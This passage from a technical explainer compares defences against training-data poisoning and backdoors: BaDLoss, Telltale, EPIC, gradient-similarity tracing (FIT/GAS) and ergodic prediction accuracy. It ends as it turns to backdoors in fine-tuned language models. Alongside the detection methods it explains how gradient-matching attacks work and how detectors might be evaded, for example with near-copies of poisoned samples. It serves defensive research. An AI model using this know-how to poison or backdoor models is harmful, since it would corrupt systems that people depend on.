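| Random noise, blended in | 100.0% → 1.7% | 98.5% → 67.3% | 72.7% → 3.7% |
| Dimple pattern, blended in | 99.9% → 3.1% | 100.0% → 34.0% | 94.9% → 1.0% |
| Stripes, clean-label | 18.9% → 19.9% | 57.0% → 60.7% | 79.4% → 30.6% |
| Narcissus, clean-label | 75.6% → 0.7% | – | – |
| Change to image frequencies | 100.0% → 0.8% | 99.7% → 33.8% | 51.5% → 0.8% |
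| Average | 79.2% → 4.0% | 74.4% → 32.7% | 74.0% → 13.1% |

The method did best on CIFAR-10, but Alex and colleagues tuned it on that dataset and used the same settings for the other two. The GTSRB results are probably a better guide to what a defender would get on new data. The researchers suspect that trajectories vary more in a small dataset, which would explain why the simple patch partly survived on Imagenette.

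Some of the results look unstable. On GTSRB, the noise attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time when it was the only attack, but 10.3% when five others were also present. On CIFAR-10 with all seven attacks present, the paper gives two success rates for the noise attack, 6.2% and 29.7%, in what seems to be the same setting. It doesn't report how much the results vary across repeated runs.

### Why BaDLoss rejects so much

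Rejecting 40% of a dataset is a lot when an attacker has poisoned 1% of it. Alex and colleagues chose the figure by trying different shares on CIFAR-10 with all seven attacks present, which together poisoned about 8% of the images:

| Share rejected | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| none | 81% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 40% | 11% |
| 50% | 6% |

Rejecting the highest-scoring 10% of images made no difference. It would have removed all the poisoned samples if they had scored highest, so many clean images must lie farther from the probes than much of the poison does. BaDLoss works mainly by keeping samples that look very ordinary, and less by recognising the poison.

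Attack success rates also don't measure how many poisoned samples BaDLoss found. The paper reports only one detection rate, 95.1% for GTSRB with all attacks present. With a single attack on 500 CIFAR-10 images, precision can't exceed 2.5%, since BaDLoss rejects about 20,000 images. Losing clean images lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.9% to 85.1%.

The rejected samples can still help identify the target class. Suppose BaDLoss rejects all 500 relabelled images, and the other 19,500 it rejects are spread evenly across the ten classes. The target label then appears 2,450 times among the rejected samples, and every other label 1,950 times. As with the lowest-loss samples, the defender would need the counts from an earlier clean run for comparison.

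BaDLoss doesn't take a sample's class into account. There are about 25 probes per class in CIFAR-10 and about six in GTSRB, so the 50 nearest probes have to include some from other classes. The score therefore shows whether the network learned a sample at a normal pace for the dataset, which isn't necessarily a normal pace for its class. Alex and colleagues suggest including a fixed number of probes from each class, but they didn't test this.

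### Telltale

Gao and colleagues looked at raw loss trajectories too, and found them hard to separate even for a white square used as a universal trigger. In a two-dimensional plot of the trajectories, the poisoned samples lay scattered among the clean ones. This fits the weak ranking in BaDLoss, which measures distances between raw trajectories. Their own detector, Telltale, transforms the trajectories before comparing them, and it uses the part of training that BaDLoss never reaches:

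1. Train a network on the whole dataset and record every sample's loss. When the validation loss has barely changed for several epochs, treat the network as converged, and continue for a fixed number of epochs.
2. Discard the losses from before convergence. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, this leaves epochs 93 to 120.
3. Train an encoder to compress each remaining trajectory into a short list of numbers, called a code, from which a decoder can reconstruct the trajectory. The encoder is an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sequence one value at a time.
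4. Apply a Fourier transform to each code.
5. Group the results with DBSCAN, a clustering method that finds dense groups and outliers, and remove the samples it identifies as poisoned.

Detection depends on the ratio $d/w$, not on the difference in losses alone. Telltale discards the early epochs, when the losses differ most, because the clean losses scatter less after convergence. The table compares Telltale with a version that keeps the full trajectory.

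| CIFAR-10 attack | Full trajectory: detection / false positives | Late part only: detection / false positives |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, universal | 90.2% / 2.1% | 99.9% / 0.2% |
| BadNets, partial | 89.0% / 2.5% | 97.3% / 0.3% |
| Narcissus | 84.0% / 4.3% | 96.0% / 0.6% |

### What the Fourier transform captures

The Fourier transform rewrites a sequence as a sum of waves. For a sequence $z_0, \dots, z_{N-1}$, it computes

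$$Z_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} z_n\, e^{-2\pi i k n / N}$$

Each $Z_k$ is a complex number. Its amplitude $|Z_k|$ measures the strength of the wave in the sequence that completes $k$ cycles over the sequence's length, and its phase shows where in the cycle that wave starts. $Z_0$ is the sum of the sequence.

Suppose two samples have losses that alternate between 0.1 and 0.3 over four epochs, one starting low and the other high, while a third has a constant loss of 0.2. All three have the same mean. Measured epoch by epoch, the two alternating samples are 0.4 apart, but each is only 0.2 from the constant one, so a clustering method would fail to pair the alternating samples. Their Fourier amplitudes are both (0.8, 0, 0.4, 0), while those of the constant sample are (0.8, 0, 0, 0). Measured by amplitude, the alternating samples are therefore identical, and the constant one is 0.4 away. Amplitudes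 capture how much and how quickly a loss fluctuates, regardless of the epochs in which it is high.

All of the gain comes from splitting the complex numbers $Z_k$ into amplitude and phase. If a defender didn't split them, every distance between two samples would grow by the same factor, $\sqrt{N}$, and the samples would be no easier to separate. Gao and colleagues use both amplitude and phase. In their plots, amplitude alone separated most of the poisoned samples, and adding phase separated almost all of them.

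This explanation applies to raw loss trajectories, but Telltale transforms the encoder's code, whose entries need not correspond to epochs. A "frequency" in the code has no obvious meaning in terms of training. The evidence that the transform helps is therefore empirical. For a universal backdoor on 1% of CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues removed the steps one at a time:

| Version | Detection rate | False positive rate |
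|---|---|---|
| Without the encoder | 85.2% | 35.3% |
| Without the Fourier transform | 83.3% | 40.1% |
| Without both | 68.5% | 47.1% |

With all its steps, Telltale detected 99.9% of BadNets samples at the same poisoning rate and flagged 0.2% of the clean ones. The comparison may exaggerate the value of each step, because DBSCAN uses a fixed distance to decide which samples are neighbours, and removing a step changes the scale of the numbers it clusters. The paper doesn't mention adjusting the distance for the versions with a step removed.

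### Why DBSCAN suits clean datasets

DBSCAN has two settings, a distance and a minimum number of neighbours, which Gao and colleagues set to 5 and 4. A sample with at least the minimum number of neighbours within the distance is a core point. Core points within that distance of each other join the same cluster, along with any other samples within that distance of them. The remaining samples are outliers. The number of clusters depends on the data. A clean dataset can produce one large cluster and a few outliers, while a poisoned one can produce a second cluster if the poisoned samples lie close together. The paper doesn't specify which groups count as poisoned, but presumably everything outside the main cluster does.

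A method that always returns two clusters has to split even a clean dataset. When Gao and colleagues replaced DBSCAN with k-means, which divides the data into a chosen number of groups, k-means found 97.1% of the poisoned samples in a poisoned dataset but also flagged 51.0% of a clean one. Hierarchical clustering, which merges samples step by step until two groups remain, found all the poisoned samples but flagged 42.8% of the clean dataset. Telltale with DBSCAN flagged 1.24% of clean CIFAR-10.

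### Telltale's detection results

The table lists the main experiments. ISSBA hides a different, invisible pattern in each image.

| Data and attack | Poisoning rate | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 1% | 99.90% | 0.17% |
| CIFAR-10, Blend | 1% | 99.75% | 0.14% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 5% | 97.32% | 0.22% |
| CIFAR-10, ISSBA | 1% | 97.20% | 0.23% |
| CIFAR-10, Narcissus | 0.05% | 96.00% | 0.61% |
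| CIFAR-10, partial backdoor | 1% | 97.35% | 0.31% |
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Blend | 0.3% | 95.33% | 1.97% |
| Spoken commands, cough | 3% | 97.32% | 0.13% |
| Spoken digits, noise | 1% | 94.65% | 0.27% |
| Film reviews, misspelled word | 3% | 99.42% | 0.17% |
| Questions by topic, "Do" at the start | 1% | 95.44% | 0.38% |
| Age from face photographs, white square | 1% | 100% | 0.04% |

The last row shows a regression task, where the network outputs a number instead of a class. The attacker changed the recorded age of the poisoned faces to 50. Telltale can handle this because it needs only a loss for each sample.

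The poisoning rate made little difference for BadNets. With a different network, the detection rate rose from 98.3% when 0.5% of the images were poisoned to 99.5% when 5% were, and the false positive rate stayed near 0.2%. Telltale also did well on larger and less balanced datasets, detecting 98.7% of the samples in a partial backdoor on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and 99.2% on GTSRB, where some classes have nine times as many images as others.

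The partial backdoor on CIFAR-10 is a demanding test because its 1,000 cover images also carry the trigger. Telltale's false positive rate of 0.31% corresponds to about 150 images. If the cover images count as clean, Telltale flagged at most about 15% of them, so it wasn't simply detecting the white square.

When poison is very rare, flagged samples are less likely to be poisoned. In the Narcissus experiment, Telltale detected 24 of the 25 poisoned images (96%) but also flagged about 305 clean ones, so its precision was about 7%, compared with about 86% for BadNets. On clean CIFAR-10, it flagged about 620 images, slightly more than the roughly 580 it flagged in the BadNets experiment. The number of flagged samples therefore doesn't show whether a dataset is poisoned, even though DBSCAN can find a single cluster. The label counts may again be more informative.

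Some of the paper's results fall outside the bounds in its abstract, which gives a detection rate of at least 95.52% and a false positive rate of at most 0.61% for all evaluations. Detection rates are lower for spoken digits, questions and Adap-Blend, and false positive rates are higher for Adap-Blend, ImageNet and clean CIFAR-10. The 95.52% comes from a chart for Narcissus, but the text gives 96%. With 25 poisoned images, the detection rate in a single run must be a multiple of 4%, so some of the reported rates may be averages over several runs. The paper doesn't state how many runs there were or how much they varied.

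Gao and colleagues also examined the poisoned samples that Telltale missed, 67 for WaNet and 14 for ISSBA. The backdoored network did not give the target class for about 60% of them, and they conclude that the missed samples have no backdoor effect. This conclusion is too strong, because the network did give the target class for the other 40%. The samples for which it did not also have a high loss, so their gradients still push the weights towards the attacker's label.

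### What each method needs

| | BaDLoss | Telltale |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 250 probes | no probes, but a validation set to detect convergence |
| Epochs before flagging, CIFAR-10 | 30 | 120, or 400 for Narcissus |
| Epochs used for detection | nearly all 30 | the last 23 to 35 |
| Main settings | number of probes and neighbours, share rejected | convergence threshold, extra epochs, code length, two DBSCAN settings |
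| Samples flagged | always 40% | depends on the data |

BaDLoss needs less computation than Telltale to flag samples. Comparing 50,000 trajectories with 250 probes takes negligible computation compared with training a network, whereas Telltale needs a complete training run and then a second network for the encoder. A defender who would train the model to convergence anyway needs little extra computation, except that both methods require retraining after the flagged samples are removed.

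The probes are a practical obstacle for BaDLoss because someone has to verify 250 samples, and looking at them may not reveal an invisible or clean-label trigger. If a poisoned sample gets into the probe set, other samples with the same trigger may have a close neighbour there, which lowers their scores. Telltale avoids this risk but assumes that the poisoned samples are a minority.

Both methods need settings that a defender can't easily check. Alex and colleagues picked the 40% share by looking at attack success rates, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure those and can see only how the rejection affects clean accuracy. DBSCAN's distance of 5 makes sense only for values on a particular scale, which a different loss function or encoder could change. Gao and colleagues report using the same two DBSCAN settings in all their experiments, including those on audio and text,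 which is somewhat reassuring.

Neither team tested an attacker who tries to imitate clean loss trajectories. Alex and colleagues describe an attacker who repeatedly trains a substitute network and adjusts the trigger until the losses match, but they consider this too computationally demanding to be practical. That seems doubtful for a small image network, since a few dozen training runs take little compute, though the attacker would also have to guess the defender's training setup. Adap-Blend doesn't test this either, because its designers aimed to hide poisoned samples in the network's internal representation, not in its losses. The two teams also didn't test label flips without a trigger. BaDLoss should reject many of those, because the network learns them slowly, but it is unclear how Telltale would handle them after the network has memorised them.

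No outside group appears to have published a replication of either method. A committee at the conference that published Telltale checked its code and marked the results as reproduced. That check covered only the partial backdoor on CIFAR-10 and used processed data supplied by the authors, so it supports the analysis of the trajectories more than the training runs that produced them. Alex and colleagues have also released their code.

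## Finding the samples behind one misclassified input

In a clean-label attack on a single target input, the poisoned samples have no wrong label to raise their loss and no trigger to lower it. They can also be so few that their class average barely moves. None of the tests of BaDLoss and Telltale described above included such an attack. To succeed, the poisoned samples must still change the model's answer for the target input, and a training sample can change the model only through its gradient. The two detectors in this section therefore compare gradients. EPIC compares the samples of a class with one another, while FIT compares training samples with an input that the defender wants to check.

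### How correctly labelled samples teach a wrong answer

Take the earlier example of a bird photograph that should come out as "dog". The direct way would be to add that photograph to the training set with the label "dog". Call its gradient $g^*$. Each step against $g^*$ would lower the loss $L^*$ that the bird has with the wrong label. In a clean-label attack, altered photographs of dogs have to produce the same effect. When the training program takes a step of size $\alpha$ against the gradient $g$ of one of these dogs, the bird's loss changes by about

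$$L^*(\theta - \alpha g) - L^*(\theta) \approx -\alpha \,\langle g^*, g\rangle$$

The step moves the bird towards "dog" whenever the inner product is positive, meaning the two gradients point in similar directions. Witches' Brew, usually called gradient matching, optimises this alignment directly. Another attack, Bullseye Polytope, surrounds the bird with altered dogs in the network's internal representation, which also aligns the gradients at the last layer.

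Only the average has to match. Suppose the altered dogs' gradients are equally long, each has a cosine similarity of $c$ with $g^*$, and they are otherwise unrelated. Two of them then have a similarity of only $c^2$ with each other, while the average of $n$ of them has a similarity with $g^*$ of

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{c^2 + (1-c^2)/n}}$$

With $c = 0.3$ and $n = 40$, these values are 0.09 and 0.89, so forty gradients that look almost unrelated can together closely match the mislabelled bird's gradient.

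### Why loss and confidence filters fail

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, looked for the smallest subset of 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images that still made an attack succeed, and called these images effective poisons. With gradient matching and a network trained from scratch, about 8% of the images (40) were effective. With Bullseye Polytope and transfer learning, where only the last layer of an existing network is trained, about 90% were. Their explanation is that a barely visible change can seldom make an image match a gradient over the whole network, but can often make it match the gradient of one layer, which has far fewer weights. The 8% is best read as an estimate, because 500 images have too many subsets to test, and the researchers say only that they tried different combinations.

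They then tried the obvious filters, dropping the samples with the highest loss or the lowest confidence during training, at several thresholds. Both filters removed many clean samples and failed to eliminate the effective poisons. At different points in training, the effective poisons lay among the other images of their own class, among images of the target input's class, or between the two. A loss filter doesn't flag an image in the middle of its own class, even if the image's gradient helps the attacker.

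This result covers simple thresholds, not the full loss trajectories that BaDLoss and Telltale use. But it shows that a defender can't rely on looking for difficult samples to find the poisoned ones in this attack.

### EPIC

Yang and colleagues found that the gradients of effective poisons became more similar to $g^*$ during training but, after a few epochs, were very different from one another. They also no longer resembled the gradients of their own class. Their method, EPIC (Effective Poison Identification), drops such isolated samples while the network trains:

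1. Train normally for a warm-up period of 10 to 30 epochs.
2. For each class, choose a number of medoids. These are actual samples, chosen so that every sample in the class has a gradient close to that of at least one medoid.
3. Assign every sample to the nearest medoid in its class.
4. Drop each medoid that has no sample assigned to it except itself.
5. Continue training on the remaining samples, and repeat steps 2 to 4 every few epochs (every 10 in a 200-epoch run).

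For example, suppose six samples have gradients that are single numbers, namely 0, 0.1, 0.2, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0. The best three medoids are one of the first three samples, one of the next two, and 3.0. Because 3.0 is alone in its cluster, EPIC drops it. With four medoids, at least one of the five ordinary samples would also be alone in its cluster, and EPIC would drop that too. The number of medoids therefore controls how many clean samples the defender loses. Yang and colleagues set it to 10%, 20% or 30% of the dataset, or 500 to 1,500 medoids per class at the start in CIFAR-10.

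Finding the best medoids exactly takes too much computation, so EPIC adds them one at a time, choosing the one that reduces the distances most. It also replaces full gradients with the gradient with respect to the last layer's input, which takes little more computation than the loss. If $W$ holds that layer's weights and $\delta$ is the vector of output-layer errors, this gradient is $W^\top\delta$. Two dog images with the same predicted probabilities therefore have the same gradient, however different they look. A dog that the network mistakes for a cat has a high loss, but many other difficult dogs share its error pattern, so it can stay in the dataset. A dog with a rare combination of errors is more likely to be alone in its cluster. This probably explains much of EPIC's advantage over a loss filter.

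The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned. Sleeper Agent is a backdoor attack that also matches gradients. In fine-tuning, the whole network continues to train.

| Attack | Training | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | from scratch | 45% → 1% | 94.95% → 90.26% |
| Sleeper Agent | from scratch | 78.54% → 11.55% | 94.42% → 88.28% |
| Bullseye Polytope | last layer only | 86% → 1% | 94.69% → 94.80% |
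| Feature collision | last layer only | 40% → 0% | 94.68% → 94.81% |
| Bullseye Polytope | fine-tuning | 80% → 0% | 92.24% → 92.38% |

EPIC doesn't lower accuracy when the network starts from a trained representation, but it lowers accuracy by about five or six points when the network trains from scratch. Using fewer medoids reduces that loss. With 10% medoids, gradient matching had a success rate of 2.3% and the network's accuracy was 92.5%. With 30%, those figures were 0.7% and 87.1%. The 200-epoch run took 10 to 32 minutes longer than ordinary training, which took 78 minutes. The results in the first and third rows are each based on 100 poisoned datasets, and the others on 20.

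When the attacker could make changes twice as large, gradient matching succeeded on 90% of 20 datasets after 40 epochs of training without a defence. EPIC reduced this to 10% with 10% medoids and to 0% with 20% medoids.

### Does EPIC find the poison?

In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) ran EPIC as a baseline for their own detector and counted the poisoned and clean samples that EPIC dropped. They used 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and 250 in Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes. The detection and false positive rates below are calculated from their counts, and the ranges cover three sizes of alteration.

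| Attack and training | Samples removed | Detection rate | False positive rate | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, last layer only | about 9,200 | 75–91% | 18% | 15–35% → 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope, last layer only | about 9,250 | 85–96% | 18% | 95–100% → 0–15% |
| Gradient matching, from scratch | 19,400–20,200 | 12% | 39–41% | 75–100% → 5–10% |
| Bullseye Polytope, Tiny ImageNet, from scratch | about 40,000 | 35% | 40% | 30% → 30% |

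When only the last layer was trained, EPIC found most of the poison, although about 95% of what it removed was clean. Against gradient matching, it removed clean samples at more than three times the rate of poisoned ones. Discarding 40% of the data at random would have removed about 200 poisoned images, while EPIC removed fewer than 60.

The attack still mostly failed, even though the poisoned share of the remaining data rose from 1% to about 1.5%. This fits the idea that about 40 images cause the misclassification, if EPIC removed those 40. Losing two fifths of the data may also have changed training enough to disrupt an attack designed for the full dataset. The counts can't distinguish these explanations, but putting only the removed poisons back and retraining would be a good test, because the attack should work again if they were the effective ones. Either way, EPIC's list is useless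 for inspection here, because only about 3 in 1,000 of the images it removed were poisoned.

The results on Tiny ImageNet also conflict. Yang and colleagues reported that EPIC reduced Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 40% to 0%, but they tested only ten poisoned datasets. Zero successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. Han and colleagues used 20 datasets and found no reduction.

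Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could evade EPIC by making effective poisons that form clusters. They did not test this attack, but expect it to be difficult to optimise. An attacker who can add samples may find it easier to insert a near-copy of each poisoned image. EPIC drops a medoid only if no other sample is assigned to it, and a near-copy would usually be assigned to the same medoid as the original.

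### Influence on one input

EPIC needs no knowledge of the target input, but it always drops samples and doesn't show whether an attack took place. In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) instead start with an input and look for the training samples responsible for the model's prediction.

The approximation above already provides an estimate. A step on training sample $i$ changes the loss on a test input by an amount proportional to the inner product of their gradients. An existing method, TracInCP, adds up these inner products over a set of saved checkpoints $\mathcal{T}$, which are copies of the weights from different points in training:

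$$I_i = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \frac{\alpha_t}{b} \,\langle g_i^{(t)}, \hat g^{(t)} \rangle$$

Here $b$ is the batch size and $\hat g$ is the gradient of the loss on the test input, with the finished model's prediction as the label, so the defender doesn't need the correct label to compute the score. The training program doesn't have to store gradients, because the defender can recompute them from the checkpoints. For a network with 11 million weights, each checkpoint takes about 44 megabytes.

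Hammoudeh and Lowd tested such estimates on an easy problem. They trained networks to distinguish frogs from airplanes using 10,000 photographs, and added 150 handwritten zeros labeled "airplane". Networks trained without the zeros gave close to random answers for new handwritten zeros, while those trained with them always answered "airplane", so the 150 zeros were clearly responsible. Yet none of the four existing methods they tried consistently put the zeros among the five most influential samples.

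This is because the networks learned the zeros almost perfectly. The loss on the zeros was usually several orders of magnitude lower than on the photographs, and a sample with a low loss has a small gradient. Each zero also seems unimportant because the networks can learn the same rule from the other 149. The estimate therefore gives low scores to the members of an effective poisoned group and high scores to difficult photographs.

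### Renormalising the gradients

Their remedy is to divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. TracInCP then becomes a sum of cosine similarities, which they call GAS (gradient aggregated similarity):

$$\text{GAS}_i = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \frac{\alpha_t}{b} \,\frac{\langle g_i^{(t)}, \hat g^{(t)} \rangle}{\|g_i^{(t)}\| \, \|\hat g^{(t)}\|}$$

In a hypothetical network with only two weights, the suspect input has the gradient $(1, 0)$. This example omits the factor $\alpha_t/b$ because it is the same for every sample at a given checkpoint.

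| Training sample | Gradient | Length | Inner product | Renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, difficult | (3, 4) | 5 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Poisoned, well learned | (0.04, 0.03) | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| Clean, well learned | (−0.03, 0.04) | 0.05 | −0.03 | −0.6 |

Before renormalisation, the difficult clean sample scores 75 times as high as the poisoned one. Afterwards, the poisoned sample ranks first by a small margin. A second checkpoint can widen the gap. Suppose the difficult sample's gradient is now $(-1.5, 2)$, the poisoned sample's is $(0.004, 0.003)$, and the input's is unchanged. The summed inner products are 1.5 for the difficult sample and 0.044 for the poisoned one, so the difficult sample still ranks first. The renormalised sums are 0 for the difficult sample and 1.6 for the poisoned one. Summing renormalised scores favours samples that support the prediction at every checkpoint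 over those that support it only at some.

Dividing by the length of $\hat g$ also matters, because that length tends to be large early in training and whenever the network's current prediction differs from its final one. Without the division, a few such checkpoints could dominate the sum.

The new score measures how consistently a sample pushed in the relevant direction instead of how much it contributed to the weights, which makes it more useful for finding a group of samples that act together. In the experiment with the zeros, renormalising improved the ranking for every estimator, by up to 25 times on a measure that combines precision and detection rate. GAS produced the best ranking. A variant, GAS-L, divides each layer's gradient by its own length. In one backdoor experiment, the first and last layers held only 0.04% of the weights but accounted for more than half of the gradient's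 length, so they could outweigh the other layers.

### Looking for an abnormal group

If the defender already knows which input the attacker changed, ranking the training samples by GAS may be enough. Otherwise, Hammoudeh and Lowd search for the input with FIT, a framework for identifying targets:

1. For each input to be checked, compute the GAS of every training sample.
2. Subtract the median of these scores and divide by a robust measure of their spread. The mean and the standard deviation would be unsuitable, because the poisoned samples themselves would shift them.
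3. Take the $\kappa$-th largest result as the input's anomaly score. With $\kappa = 10$, the score is high only if at least ten training samples are unusually influential.
4. Rank the inputs by this score and examine the highest.

The scores roughly follow a normal distribution for an ordinary input, but for a target input the poisoned samples form a separate group with much higher scores. Grouping by class generally improved detection here too. The median and spread came only from training samples with the predicted label, and each input was compared only with inputs that received the same prediction.

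To remove the attack, the defender deletes the samples above a cutoff, retrains, and repeats until the model no longer gives the attacker's answer. The attack success rate on that input is then zero by construction, so the informative results are how many poisoned and clean samples the procedure removed. This table gives them for GAS:

| Attack | Poisoned samples | Success before | Detection rate | False positive rate |
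|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor, burst of noise | 300 in about 3,000 | 99.8% | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Image backdoor, altered pixels or added noise | 150 in 10,000 | 90.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% |
| Text, one target phrase | 50 in about 67,000 | 97.9% | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| Images, one target input, clean-label | 50 in 25,000 | 77.9% | 65.1% | 0.02% |

Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. In the last experiment, the procedure removed about 33 poisoned images and 5 clean ones, a precision of roughly 87%. EPIC's precision in transfer learning was about 5%, but the comparison strongly favors FIT, which was given the target input in these removal tests.

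In a separate test of finding that input, FIT ranked the targets of both backdoors and of the text attack almost perfectly. For the clean-label image attack, the mean of one divided by the target's rank was above 0.8, so the target came first in more than 60% of runs. Hammoudeh and Lowd convert this value to an average rank better than 1.25, but the mean of a reciprocal doesn't determine the mean rank. If the target came first in 80% of runs and hundredth in the rest, the value would be about 0.80 and the average rank about 21.

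Another test used an attacker who knew about GAS and tried to keep it low while creating the poison, with 40 images instead of 50. The rank measure fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and the detection rate during removal ranged from 17.5% to 85%, depending on the pair of classes. The procedure still stopped the attack and removed at most 0.18% of the clean data.

Low detection rates are a concern because the stopping rule can end the search while poison remains, since an attack's outcome varies with the random seed. If the remaining poison would succeed in 40% of training runs, there is a 60% chance that the next retrained model assigns the input a different class and the defender stops too early. Retraining with several seeds before stopping would reduce this risk.

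FIT can miss an attack that uses fewer than $\kappa$ samples, or one so large (10% of the data, for example) that its samples no longer count as outliers. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that GAS performs less well when the training data are unbalanced, even when training uses one pooled dataset. A rare class, like the trucks in the vehicle-sound data, would make the data unbalanced.

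### Ergodic prediction accuracy

FIT has to compare each suspect input with every training sample at every checkpoint. To reduce this work, the defender can reuse the training gradients for many inputs, or rank all the inputs using only the last checkpoint and run the full comparison on only the top tenth. Even with these shortcuts, it helps to know where to look first.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, show that inputs differ greatly in how easy they are to attack. They used gradient matching to attack 100 CIFAR-10 test images of airplanes, targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with eight training runs per image-class pair. The average success rate was 79%. The attack succeeded in all eight runs for about 59% of the pairs, and in less than 40% of the runs for 17% of the pairs.

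To predict this without carrying out an attack, they train a network $R$ times on clean data for $E$ epochs each, and record how often it classifies the test input correctly. They call the result ergodic prediction accuracy:

$$\text{EPA} = \frac{1}{RE}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{e=1}^{E} c_r^{(e)}$$

Here $c_r^{(e)}$ is 1 if the network from run $r$ classifies the input correctly after epoch $e$, and 0 if it doesn't. An input that the network learns early and never forgets has an EPA near 1. For CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues used 100 runs of 40 epochs, which take as much training time as 20 ordinary 200-epoch runs.

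In each class, Xu and colleagues attacked the 50 inputs with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest. For airplanes, gradient matching succeeded on 47.3% of attempts against high-EPA inputs and 93.8% against low-EPA ones. This gap may be partly an artefact, because the clean model already predicted the attacker's label in 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of input and attacker's label. They excluded these combinations from a later analysis but don't mention doing so here. The transfer-learning test avoids most of this problem, because every chosen input was classified correctly at the end of every clean run. In that test, Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 49.8% of high-EPA inputs and 94.7% of low-EPA ones, and feature collision on 1.2% and 28.4%.

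Comparing extremes also makes EPA look more predictive than it is for ordinary inputs. Among 200 randomly chosen airplanes, EPA's correlation with attack success was −0.51 for Bullseye Polytope and −0.14 for gradient matching, where it explained about 2% of the variation.

EPA was most useful against small attacks. For images of dogs, gradient matching with 500 poisoned images succeeded on nearly every input. With 50, it succeeded in 26% of runs on high-EPA inputs and 66% on low-EPA ones. EPA failed on Tiny ImageNet, where attacks in one test succeeded more often on high-EPA inputs (66%) than on low-EPA ones (25%). Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, since each class has only 500 training images.

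The finished model's confidence can't replace the training history, which holds information that the final output lacks. In one test, two groups of airplanes both had an average confidence above 99.8%, but the attack succeeded 47% of the time in the group with an EPA of 0.996 and 91% of the time in the group with an EPA of 0.925. The second group contained only high-confidence inputs, so the test doesn't prove that confidence is useless in general.

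### Choosing which inputs to check

Before any misclassification occurs, a defender can prioritize the inputs with the lowest EPA, as Xu and colleagues advise. Inputs whose misclassification would cause serious harm also deserve priority, whatever their EPA, because nearly half of the attacks succeeded even on the airplanes that were hardest to attack.

A second measure, the poisoning distance, can rank the wrong classes by how likely the attacker was to be aiming for them. It is the size of the smallest single gradient step that makes a clean model assign the input to a given wrong class. Computing it for all nine wrong classes takes 1.3 seconds per input and model. For eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the wrong class that was easiest to induce had a smaller average distance than the one that was hardest to induce.

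Once the model has misclassified something, the order should be different. A mistake on a low-EPA input is unremarkable, since clean models make it too. Xu and colleagues give figures for three images of cars, and the last column divides the attack success rate by the error rate in clean runs:

| EPA | Wrong in clean runs | Attack success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9988 | 0.12% | 22.2% | 185 |
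| 0.6775 | 32.3% | 90.3% | 2.8 |
| 0.0275 | 97.3% | 98.6% | 1.01 |

The first car is the hardest to attack, but a mistake on it is by far the strongest evidence of an attack. The ratio is rough because EPA includes the early epochs, when any network makes more mistakes. A defender with a list of misclassified inputs should therefore run FIT first on those with the highest EPA.

Using EPA this way requires clean training data, such as an older version of the dataset that the defender trusts. If the runs used to compute EPA contain the poison, they will often misclassify the target input too, which lowers its EPA and makes the mistake look unsurprising. When inputs have no verified labels, Xu and colleagues replace the true class with the class that the network predicts most often. This works well for easy inputs. In the 40% of test images with the most consistent predictions, that class was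 correct 98% of the time. But if the poisoned runs consistently predict the attacker's chosen class, the target input will look easy to classify and hard to attack.

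## Fine-tuning language models, where each sample is seen only a few times

A language model gains most of its abilities in pretraining, on a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of examples, usually instructions paired with the desired responses, and often lasts only one to three epochs. A sample's loss trajectory then has one to three values, which is too few for most of the methods described so far. A defender must use gradients from one or a few checkpoints and group samples by something other than class.

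### What few-epoch training leaves out

*Watch the Weights (2025)* fine-tuned models on 1,252 samples for three epochs, and the backdoor was in place at about the end of the first, so even three epochs may give only one useful measurement of each sample. In a one-epoch run, the program computes each sample's loss once, just before training on it. That loss shows how well the model predicts the response from what it has already learned, including from earlier poisoned samples. If a group of samples shares a backdoor, the later ones should have a lower loss than the earlier ones. A defender could therefore plot a group's loss against the training step, though this suggestion is untested.

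The loss is also harder to read. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a sample's loss averages over the $T$ tokens of the response:

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the instruction and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. Suppose an attacker appends a ten-token advertisement with a loss of 5 per token to a response whose other tokens have a loss of 0.5. If the original response has 5 tokens, the average loss rises from 0.5 to 3.5. If it has 190 tokens, the average rises only to about 0.73, which an ordinary difficult response could easily reach. Storing the loss of every token would avoid this dilution.

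The model can also do much of the task before fine-tuning. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B correctly answered 54.8% of the questions in FreebaseQA, a trivia dataset, before fine-tuning and 63.7% afterwards. Clean samples therefore start with a fairly low loss, which leaves less room for differences in learning speed. But the pretrained model is also a useful reference, because it hasn't been trained on the suspect data.

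### Which earlier methods still apply

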